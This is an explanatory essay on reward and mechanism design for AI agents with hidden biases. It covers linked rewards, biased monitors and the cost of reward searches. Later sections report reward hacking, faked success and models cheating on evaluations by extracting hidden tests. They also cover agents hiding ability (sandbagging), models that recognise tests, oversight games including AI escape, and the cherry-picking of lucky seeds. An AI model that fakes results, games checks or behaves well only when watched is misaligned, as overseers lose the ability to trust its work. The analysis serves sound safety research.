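Linking two agents' rewards can help when neither agent's bias is known. Suppose two agents each choose an action and the designer wants both to match the right level, θ. One aims too high by b and the other too low by the same amount. The designer fines each of them k times the squared difference between their actions. Each agent weighs its own aim against the fine, and they settle at

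θ + b/(1 + 2k) and θ − b/(1 + 2k).

With a bias of 0.3 and k = 4.5, each agent misses by 0.03. Raising k to 49.5 reduces the error to 0.003. The agents compete to pull each other towards their own aims, and the right action lies between them.

This is the simplest case of a more general result. Bergemann and colleagues let the second agent's bias be any known function of the first's, as long as one bias falls when the other rises and both reach zero together. The remaining gap between the actions determines both biases, so the designer can build rewards that use the gap to cancel them. She can make the errors as small as she likes by adjusting the rewards.

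The simple fine only pulls the agents towards each other. If both aimed 0.3 too high, they would agree, incur no fine and stay 0.3 too high. With biases of 0.3 and −0.1 and k = 4.5, they would end up 0.12 and 0.08 too high. Models trained on similar data may well err in the same direction, and competition between them would then do little to correct them. How best to link rewards when the biases follow no known pattern is an open problem.

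### A menu for a biased monitor

Another of the paper's models has a weak monitor that can't do the strong agent's job but can tell how biased the agent is, perhaps by reading its reasoning. This monitor sets the terms before the strong agent acts, whereas the Princeton auditor checked finished answers. The monitor has its own bias, w, so its preferred action is θ + w.

Giving the monitor more power lets it use more of what it knows, but also lets it act on its own bias. Suppose the monitor's bias, w, is 0.1 and the strong agent's bias is either 0 or 0.3. By the paper's formulas, the designer should let the monitor only approve or reject the agent if fewer than about 9 per cent of strong agents are biased, choose the agent's permissions if between 9 and 12 per cent are, and set the agent's rewards freely if more than 12 per cent are, even though the action will then always be 0.1 too high.

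The designer can do better still by restricting the monitor to a well-chosen menu of reward schedules. Each schedule corresponds to a claim, b̂, about the strong agent's bias. For actions a between 0 and 1, the reward is

r(a) = −2b̂a.

An agent with bias b then aims for θ + b − b̂, so it chooses θ if the claimed bias b̂ is accurate. However, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would want to understate b by 0.1, so that the strong agent aims for the monitor's own preferred target, θ + 0.1.

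To prevent this, each schedule includes two extreme actions, such as 1.6 and −0.6, that would be very bad for both the human and the monitor. The schedule sets the rewards for these actions so that the strong agent takes one only if the monitor has misstated its bias. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the strong agent chooses 1.6 in the tenth of cases where θ is above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss is then 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it reports the bias truthfully. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the size of w, and this limit determines how extreme the two actions must be.

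The scheme relies on the monitor measuring the strong agent's bias exactly. An honest monitor that underestimated it by 0.05 would trigger the extreme action in 5 per cent of cases. The designer's expected loss would then be about 0.02, twice her loss if she let an accurate monitor with a bias of 0.1 set the rewards freely. With real agents, the principal would also have to deliberately leave a harmful action possible to serve as the extreme action.

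### Do AI agents have preferences?

All these results treat an agent as maximising something. Bergemann and colleagues suggest several ways to understand this. Taken literally, an agent's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. Alternatively, if a system's choices are consistent, an observer can describe it as if it were maximising a utility function, whatever happens inside it. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. Economists describe people this way without knowing how the brain makes each choice. Preferences can also be a standard that AI agents may move towards as they compete in markets, because others could exploit inconsistent choices.

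The evidence that language models choose consistently is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that models' choices between outcomes became more coherent as the models grew. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But it also found that adding an option to a menu could change how models chose between the existing ones, and that nearly all the open models tended to favour the first option. These effects matter because mechanisms often work by offering a menu.

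*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a stricter test of seven open models. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one ranking did. A model's preferences may therefore change from one answer to the next, and rewards that suit one set of preferences may fail with another.

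Even consistent choices may not predict how an agent will work. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes consistently but wrote no better when a preferred outcome was at stake. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), agents acted on their stated payoffs in 95 per cent of cases under one procedure. Under another, most of their shortfall came from not acting on their own model of the user. The "as if" view is safest when the designer has tested it on the same kind of decision that the rewards will govern. Training rewards depend less on this view because they change behaviour directly.

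### Promises, prices and known biases

The designer must also commit to the rules she sets. For example, when bias rises with capability and both agents get a cap of 0.71, the designer would like to tighten the stronger agent's cap to 0.6 once it has shown what it can do. An agent that expects this will hide its ability. According to *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, if the designer can't commit, testing helps her only when the agent's memory is imperfect. Commitment is awkward for an automated search because it changes the rules in response to what agents do.

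The paper also treats rewards as free and unlimited. Under this assumption, one of its theorems shows that the designer can get any behaviour the agents are able to carry out, provided there are at least two agents, any agent can claim to be any type, and different types hold different beliefs about the other agents. She scores each agent on how well the beliefs of its reported type predict the other agents' reports, and multiplies the score by a number large enough that the reward for honesty outweighs any gain from lying. She also cancels the agent's own payoff from obeying and bans all other behaviour.

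The multiplier can be very large. If one type puts the chance of meeting a certain kind of agent at 50 per cent and another puts it at 51 per cent, it can take a multiplier of 5,000 to outweigh a gain of 1 from lying. The designer also has to know what each type believes. Bergemann and colleagues present the theorem as a benchmark and cite a 2026 experiment by Qiu, Carroll and Allen that used a more practical version. In that experiment, scoring models against each other's answers recovered most of the accuracy lost to deceptive training.

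*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) instead assumes that a firm's owner has to take the agent's reward rule as given and can't enforce how the agent uses its computing capacity. In the model, market prices give the agent some reason to do useful work, but there can be two equilibria, one in which agents divert little capacity to their own ends and another in which they divert a lot. Developers control training, so they are closer to Bergemann's designer. A company that rents a finished model is closer to Pinter's owner, because it can change the model's permissions and instructions but usually not its training rewards.

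Quadratic losses make the mathematics easy, but they suit only some tasks. They assume that errors vary in size along a single scale and that small errors do little harm. Some errors, such as deleting the wrong database, don't fit on such a scale. The monitor's menu also depends on the agent's losses being quadratic, because otherwise a reward with a constant slope wouldn't shift the agent's aim by the same amount in every situation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes more generally that handing over every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, even if the agent is transparent, but that handing over particular kinds can make sense with moderate misalignment.

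The most demanding assumption is that the designer knows how bias changes with capability. If caps are her only tool, whether testing helps depends on whether more capable agents are more or less biased. If she wrongly expects bias to fall with capability, she will give the most biased agents the loosest caps. If she wrongly expects it to rise, she will set a single cap and lose the benefit of testing. *Friend or Foe* (2025) avoids the question by supposing that an agent wants either to help the designer or to hurt her. The designer then limits the damage by restricting the agent's information and discretion, rather than by testing which kind of agent she has.

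### Using the theory in a search

The theory could narrow a search by ruling out behaviour that no rewards can support. If there are finitely many types, situations and actions, a linear program can quickly determine whether any rewards for actions would produce a given pattern of behaviour. A search could propose patterns, discard those that fail this test, and train agents only under rewards that support the remaining patterns. Finding the best pattern is still hard in general, because there may be too many to check.

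Sometimes the theory also shows that the solution has a simple shape. In the sandbagging model, the cap must never fall as the test score rises. With ten bands of scores and ten possible caps, there are 10 billion schedules, but only 92,378 of them meet this condition.

A designer could also use the same conditions to check schemes that a search has already found. For each agent type on the list, a program would look for the combination of a false report and a disobedient action that earns the agent the most reward. If that combination earned more than honesty and obedience, the designer would know that the scheme had done well only because the agents in the inner loop hadn't discovered the combination. A scheme that passed could still fail with an agent type missing from the list, or if training ended in a different equilibrium.

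Auction designers already build theory into their searches. Liu and colleagues' repair step makes every candidate auction reward honest bidding, and Novikov lists "menu architectures" among the methods of automated design. A bidder can't gain by lying if her menu of options doesn't depend on her own bid and the program gives her the option that is best according to that bid. Nobody appears to have published a comparable search over reward schemes for AI agents with hidden abilities. Bergemann and colleagues don't attempt one, and the Princeton researchers chose their eight reward profiles by hand.

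In Bergemann's framework, the designer sets the rules once, with fixed beliefs about the agents. A search could make up for this limitation. An economist writing on the blog Knowledge Problem argues that AI agents need rules that respond to feedback, and someone with the authority to revise them. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to agents whose aims and abilities change, and whose current behaviour affects their future permissions. The designer still commits in advance, but to a rule for how the terms will change. A search could look for such rules, and agents would then know from the start how their behaviour would affect their later treatment.

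## Cost, noise and agents that change during the search

Even if a score measures exactly what the principal wants, the designer usually has to train an agent to get one. The cost of a search over rewards therefore depends on

training runs = candidates per round × rounds × repeats.

Eureka generates 16 candidates in each of five rounds, which takes 80 runs if each candidate is run once. An evolutionary search with 50 candidates per generation, 20 generations and each candidate run three times takes 3,000. Chang and colleagues' timings for R2E imply 2.3 to 36 minutes per run on one consumer graphics card, so 3,000 runs would take about 5 to 75 days on that card.

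Those runs trained small networks to control simulated robots, and language models take longer to train. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the agents that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The researchers chose models with no more than about 4 billion parameters so that each training run would take less than two hours. At two hours each, 3,000 runs would still take one processor about eight months. Their search used nine agents for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

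In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways to search for the algorithms that train agents. They note that such experiments can take thousands of months on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The evolutionary search that found a training algorithm called Lion tested 30,000 programs in a single run, even though it started from good hand-designed programs. Searches in which a language model proposes the programs usually test only tens of them.

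### Cheap tests before expensive ones

A designer can also save computation by giving most candidates a cheap test. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, did this for a simulated robot that has to cross a 12-metre square among up to 20 moving people. A language model writes eight reward functions and improves them in three stages:

1. **Analytic rules.** The program takes 100 recorded scenes, each with ten possible journeys. It ranks the journeys by a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions. A candidate scores well if its rewards rank the journeys in a similar order. No training is necessary, and each round takes minutes.
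2. **Light proxy rollouts.** The program trains a small policy under each candidate for 8,000 steps and tests it on 50 short journeys. The language model reads the results and edits the reward.
3. **Full training.** The program trains the full policy for 10 million steps under each candidate and tests it on 500 journeys, and the language model makes its last edits.

The table shows the amount of training and the robot's performance with the reward available after each stage. The totals assume that all eight candidates reach the last stage, as in the paper's pseudocode, although according to its text only a small subset does.

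| Reward | Rounds | Total training steps in the stage | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | – | – | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| After analytic rules | 10 | 0 | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| After proxy rollouts | 16 | 1 million | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| After full training | 3 | 240 million | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Full training in all 29 rounds would have taken 2.3 billion steps, nearly ten times as many as EvoNav used. Zhao and colleagues report that a search took 9.2 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 36 hours for CARD, an earlier system that fully trains every candidate that passes a filter. EvoNav used ten times as much language-model text as CARD, but that text cost only 21 cents.

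Most of the improvement came from the proxy rollouts, which used less than half a per cent of the training steps. The gain from the analytic rules was about as large as the margin of error. Full training barely changed the success rate, but the robot collided less and ran out of time more often. Zhao and colleagues overlook the increase in timeouts when they say the full system did best on every measure.

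These savings depend on low-compute tests ranking rewards in roughly the same order as full training would. The paper proposes to check this with rank correlations, but it reports only the distribution of performance at each stage. Those distributions would look just as similar if the low-compute test had ranked the candidates in reverse order. The paper treats a correlation above 0.5 as good enough. If scores follow a bell curve, a test with a correlation of 0.5 puts two random candidates in the right order about two times in three, compared with one time in two by chance.

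A short test is most likely to reject a good reward when the benefit comes late. In the earlier boxes example, a test that covered only the first half of the agent's life would score every reward zero. EvoNav's proxy policies get less than a thousandth of the full training, so tests on them could miss a reward whose benefit takes longer to appear. A small policy may also need more help than a large one, so a different reward may work best for it. The analytic rules can only be applied to recorded journeys, so a reward could rank all of those correctly and still encourage some new and harmful behaviour.

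A designer could measure this risk by fully training a few of the rejected candidates, chosen at random. In EvoNav, each of these training runs would take ten times as much compute as all the proxy rollouts combined.

### The best score is partly luck

Suppose a search trains 16 coding agents under 16 different rewards, and each agent can solve exactly half of all problems. The designer tests each agent on its own random sample of 200 problems. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 16 such scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the true rate, so the winner will appear to solve about 56 per cent of problems. With 80 such agents, the gap grows to 2.43 standard deviations and the winner will appear to solve nearly 59 per cent, even though it is no better than the others.

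Selection still helps when the candidates differ in true ability. If their true abilities also have a standard deviation of s, the winner of 16 is on average 1.25s better than a typical candidate and its score overstates its ability by another 1.25s, so the real gain is half the measured one.

Testing the winning agent on fresh problems gives an unbiased estimate of how good it is. This takes only one more test, but it doesn't improve the choice of winner. If the designer uses the result to choose again, those problems no longer give an unbiased estimate.

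Testing an agent on new problems doesn't show whether its reward was good, because the agent may have been lucky in training. Its starting weights and the order of its training data depend on a random seed, and another agent trained with the same reward but a different seed may do worse. In the search by Wen and colleagues, some AI agents took advantage of this by training models with many seeds, keeping the luckiest one and using it to train the next generation.

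The designer therefore has to repeat the training to judge a reward. Using four seeds per candidate halves the training noise, but 16 candidates then need 64 runs. Running all 16 once and giving the best four another four runs each takes only 32 runs, but it can drop a good reward whose first run was unlucky. If the four finalists are equally good, the highest of their new averages still overstates their true value by about 0.5s. Goldie and colleagues ran each of their searches with a single seed because of the cost, and describe this as standard practice in the field.

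Another remedy is to keep a new candidate only if it beats the current one by a set margin. If the two are equally good and each has one fresh score, the new one will score higher half the time but will win by 2s or more only 8 per cent of the time. But a margin of 2s will also reject 76 per cent of new candidates that really are better by s. The current candidate needs a fresh score for each comparison, because otherwise a lucky early score can block better candidates for the rest of the search.

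### When there are many rewards to set

The Princeton experiment had at least nine separate rewards and penalties for its solver and auditor. Ten possible values for each would give a billion combinations, so it makes sense that the researchers wrote eight complete profiles by hand. Agarwal and colleagues mention that a search could instead adjust the rewards continuously if the principal's value changes smoothly with them. In the simplest version, the designer changes one reward at a time to see whether the score rises or falls. With nine rewards, each step of the search requires ten scores, before any repeats to reduce noise.

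A language model can avoid much of this work by proposing sensible combinations, but doing so also gets harder as the number of variables grows. OPEN, one of the algorithms that Goldie and colleagues studied, calculates how to adjust an agent's weights from about 20 inputs. When a language model wrote programs for the memoryless version of this rule, many produced errors and the best one performed very badly, even though the prompt explained every input. A neural network trained by evolution could use the inputs, but people can't easily read the resulting rule.

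Gradients through the inner loop are most useful when there are thousands of parameters. Working backwards through an agent's training gives the slope for every parameter at once, so the designer doesn't have to test each one separately. Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh, who worked on learning rewards by gradient in 2018, later helped apply this idea on a much larger scale. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in Nature, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind searched for a rule for how agents learn from their rewards. The rule is a neural network that starts random. Hundreds of agents use it at the same time, each in its own environment, and the program calculates how to change the network to make the agents perform better.

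This calculation must track how each update affects later ones, which takes a lot of memory, and the effects can shrink or grow out of control. If every update multiplies the effect of an earlier change by 0.99, only 0.004 per cent of that effect remains after 1,000 updates. At 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. Researchers therefore usually limit the calculation to fewer updates, but Goldie and colleagues warn that this biases the result towards changes that bring quick benefits.

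Evolution can avoid this bias by scoring whole training runs. It also works when the score comes from a human judge, or when behaviour jumps, as it did at a bonus of 4. Goldie and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which evolution often found better learning algorithms than gradients did. Gradients are better when there are many parameters, behaviour changes smoothly, and the benefits appear within a few updates.

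### Agents that don't stay the same

The Princeton search used a single pair of models for all eight profiles and took 12,000 training steps in total. Training a separate pair for 12,000 steps under each profile would take 96,000 steps, and running each three times would take 288,000.

The method that needs less compute makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose a solver starts by guessing at every problem. A high reward for abstaining may help at first, but it will do harm once the solver abstains too readily. Averaging the reward's early and late scores doesn't show how well it works at either stage. The usual guarantees for bandit algorithms compare the result with the best single option in hindsight, but the scores in this search don't show how well a profile would have done if the controller had used it from the start.

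The Princeton controller dealt with this by gradually discounting old scores, which makes the noise worse. With a discount of 10 per cent per round, the controller never has more than the equivalent of ten rounds of scores to divide among eight profiles. Slower discounting would leave more scores to average, but more of them would describe outdated versions of the models.

### From one model to the next

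The agents also change when a developer replaces the model. Wen and colleagues scored their agents' training methods on a scale where 0 means a strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. On the task of judging which of two chat responses people prefer, the agents' best method scored 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning older methods.

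The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but, according to Anthropic, made the model worse at coding. This method relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers then tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they used the method badly, because the larger model showed only weak preferences between answers when asked to choose with a single word.

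The winning methods from the August study of alignment failures also worked on larger models, though these were still modest in size. The methods had to succeed on several benchmarks, which may have removed those that exploited a quirk of one dataset. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8, it searched on an early version of that model directly, so the result didn't depend on transfer from a small one. This is safer, but every attempt requires training the large model.

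Some of the strongest evidence that a search's results can transfer comes from the DeepMind study. Oh and colleagues discovered one version of their learning rule using 57 Atari games, and it performed well in two other collections of environments without further adjustment. A second version, which also learned from those two collections, did better on new games. The rule also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than those in the search. However, all the games came with reliable scores, and a learning rule should depend less on the task than a reward function does, because it tells an agent how to learn from whatever reward it receives.

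Goldie and colleagues found that the rules that did best during a search didn't always transfer best. In one comparison, rules written by a language model did worst in the environments used for the search and best in new ones. These rules had stayed close to a well-known algorithm that people designed to work on many tasks. A more thorough search may therefore produce a reward that fits the models used in the search too closely to be useful for their successors.

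A model may lose what it learned from a good reward when developers train it further for other purposes. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't test whether the improvements in the August study would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

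## What happens when the agents become more capable

Repeating the trials reduces random errors in a score, but it doesn't help when an agent fakes good work, because the agent does so every time. The search then makes the problem worse, because a reward under which agents fake good work can score higher than every reward under which they actually do it. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when every part of the search works correctly. More capable agents can fake more things, and their fakes are harder to spot.

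### A bonus for faked success

The earlier bonus example assumed that success was genuine. In this version, the agent can also fake a success at a cost of 0.5. The fake is worthless to the principal but passes her check with probability 0.9. With a bonus of b, faking earns the agent 0.9b − 0.5 on average, compared with 0.3b for making no effort, so it starts to fake when b reaches about 0.83. It never makes a real effort, because that earns 0.8b − 2 on average, which is less than faking earns at any bonus.

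The score depends only on whether the work passes the check, so it counts every undetected fake as a success worth 10.

| Bonus b | What the agent does | Score (measured payoff) | Principal's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | makes no effort | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | makes no effort | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| about 0.83 | fakes | 8.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | fakes | 7.2 | −1.8 |
| 4 | fakes | 5.4 | −3.6 |

The search picks the bonus of about 0.83, but the principal would do best to offer no bonus, since the agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time without one. The bonus of 4, which was the best contract when the agent couldn't fake, now loses her 3.6.

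The search also finds this bad contract more easily than it found the good one. When variations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, about 38% now produce a bonus that beats the starting score, compared with 7% before. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 5% do, compared with almost none before.

The outcome depends on how often a fake passes the check, and that rate is likely to rise as agents improve. The next table shows what the search would pick if agents got better at fooling an unchanged check.

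| Chance that a fake passes | Bonus picked | What the agent does | Score | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | makes an effort | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | makes an effort | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | fakes | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | fakes | 8.25 | −0.75 |

At first the principal only has to pay more to make honesty worthwhile. When the chance passes about 0.51, the search switches to a contract that rewards fakes. The score goes up at that point, so a designer who watched only the score would think the search had made progress.

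### Tasks that the reward leaves out

An agent can also raise its measured performance honestly, like the teachers who neglect what tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strong incentives should be in that case. If a test of basic skills is perfectly accurate, the best bonus for each unit of effort on those skills is

α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

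B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking, which the test leaves out. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is how much effort on higher-order thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills.

Suppose B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and the teacher gives up 0.4 units. The best bonus is then 0.2, although basic skills are worth 1. If the teacher gives up 0.6 units, the formula gives a bonus of −0.2, which would mean rewarding low test scores. Teachers could easily produce low scores without teaching any better, so the best bonus in practice is zero. The model assumes that teachers do some of both kinds of teaching without a bonus, just as the agent in the bonus example sometimes succeeds without one.

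Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and punctuality and attention to detail compete for the builder's limited time, the best contract of this type pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. They add that incentives should also be weaker when an agent can waste resources manipulating the measure.

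A search over bonuses can discover a flaw in the reward only if the search's score covers what the reward leaves out. In the faked-success example, the reward and the score rely on the same check, so the search can't detect the flaw.

The 1991 paper also suggests two remedies that don't require better measurement. The principal can forbid some activities instead of paying for others, and she can split the job between two workers, with strong incentives for the one whose tasks are easy to measure and weak incentives for the other. Both are practical for AI agents. For example, a developer could stop a coding agent from changing its tests, or have a separate agent review security without rewarding it for speed.

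### When a measure can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise an imperfect measure. Let J₁(π) be the true value of a policy π and J₂(π) its measured value. The measure is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the measure gives a higher score to the policy with the lower true value. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the measured value can never lower the true value.

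Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns a point for the attic and a point for the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the measure is unhackable. If it earns a point only for the attic, the measure is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

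These results depend on what the agent can do. In the bonus example, the agent passes the check 30 per cent of the time without effort and 80 per cent of the time with effort, and both rates match its real rates of success. The check is unhackable as long as those are the agent's only options. It becomes hackable once the agent learns to fake success, because faking lets it pass 90 per cent of the time without ever succeeding.

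Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a measure is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. The measure that leaves out the kitchen does neither, so it is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable measure that isn't constant and differs from the true objective, but the designer has to know enough about the true objective to find it.

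A hackable measure won't always lead to bad behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts ranking errors among policies that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term "reward hacking" only for cases where optimising the measure leads to worse results than some baseline policy. The bonus of 0.83 also meets that definition, since the principal would be better off with an agent that made no effort.

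Damage can also appear suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward at first rose with the measured reward, then collapsed as the measured reward kept rising. They conclude that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable. They advise using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

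### Models that cheat on tests

Cheating already affects how well people can measure leading models. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

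The result depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. These results matter for a search because the same behaviour can earn very different scores, and a scorer can penalise only the cheating it detects. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how a benchmark's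 scorer worked.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious ones. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A search for rewards could produce agents that avoid detection without any model planning it. If the score penalises detected cheating, the search discards rewards that produce agents that are caught cheating, but keeps those that produce honest agents or agents that cheat undetected. If cheating raises the score, the search then favours the rewards that produce undetected cheating.

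### Recognising a test

An agent that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the best of nine leading models in an earlier study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

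Suppose an agent recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real jobs for tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. If it cheats whenever it thinks nobody is testing it, it will cheat in 10 per cent of tests and 80 per cent of real jobs. A search that penalises cheating in tests would rank this agent above one that cheats in 15 per cent of both.

It is less clear how this ability grows as models improve. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness increased regularly with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked for the same pattern in 11 models and didn't find it. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the strongest internal signal of awareness fell or fluctuated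 as the models grew. The earlier study had left out Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. This may explain part of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain the Gemma 2 results.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that making a model ten times larger added only about 0.07 to its AUROC, while training models to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. The best open model reached 0.714, still below human level. How developers train a model may therefore matter as much as its size.

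These results mostly measure whether models can recognise an evaluation, usually when asked. They don't show how often models consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. EvalDetectBench explicitly leaves out that tendency because methods for measuring it are still immature. But METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, so designers can't assume that models ignore whether they are being evaluated.

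### When the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

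p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared the ratings in each game with the models' general ability, as measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The table gives their estimates for an overseer 400 points behind in general ability.

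| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Join other villagers in finding a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The success rate in Debate looks much higher than in the other games, but a Debate judge would be right half the time by guessing. Success generally fell further as the capability gap widened.

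Overseers benefited more than their opponents from greater general ability in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, stronger opponents did better because they were more likely to write a working backdoor. Once they had one, they were no better at hiding it.

The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and dividing the gap into steps helps only when overseeing is easier than deceiving. If the gap is 400 points and neither role has an advantage between equally able models, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 points would each succeed 24 per cent of the time, and both would succeed only 6 per cent of the time. If the overseer's role gives it a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and two steps both succeed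 58 per cent of the time.

Repeated oversight also gives more chances for failure. If each round independently carries a 1 per cent risk, at least one failure becomes more likely than not after 69 rounds, fewer than the 80 rounds in the Princeton search.

The experiment used simple games and models that are now old, and the opponents were prompted to play a role, so the percentages are poor forecasts for real systems. But the experiment suggests that a fixed evaluator can become less reliable if the agents improve during a search.

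### An evaluator that the search can't edit

One precaution is to keep the scoring program where neither the agents nor the designer can change it, as Gallego did with his validation code. *DualEvolve* (Gao, Mou and colleagues, 2026) takes this precaution in a system that improves programs that recommend films or products. Language-model agents rewrite the programs, and the system also revises the agents' instructions. A new program replaces the current one only if its improvement exceeds an allowance for noise that the researchers set in advance. If the new program takes twice as long to train, the improvement has to exceed 1.5 times the allowance. The agents can't change the scoring program or this acceptance rule.

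Gao and colleagues tested what could happen without such protection by adding four shortcuts to the evaluation environment. The shortcuts made the ranking task easier in two ways, inflated the score, or revealed the correct answers. They ran two searches under each of three conditions, and each pair produced 56 programs.

| What the agents knew | Programs that used shortcuts | Searches affected |
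|---|---|---|
| No shortcuts named | 0 of 56 | 0 of 2 |
| Two shortcuts named | 0 of 56 | 0 of 2 |
| All four named, with permission to use them | 25 of 56 | 1 of 2 |

In the affected search, 25 of 28 programs used shortcuts, and the winner scored 1.6961 on a scale with a maximum of 1. It wouldn't run once the researchers removed the shortcuts. The experiment shows how quickly selection can spread an exploit through a search. It is weaker evidence of dishonesty, since the agents had permission to use the shortcuts. The impossible score made this exploit easy to notice, but one that scored slightly above the programs without shortcuts might have gone unnoticed.

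Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach prevents tampering if the computer system is secure, but it doesn't prevent deception. In the faked-success example, the agent produces work that passes the principal's check without altering it. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise gained an advantage by reading hidden material, which doesn't require edit access.

### Hidden tests and hostile agents

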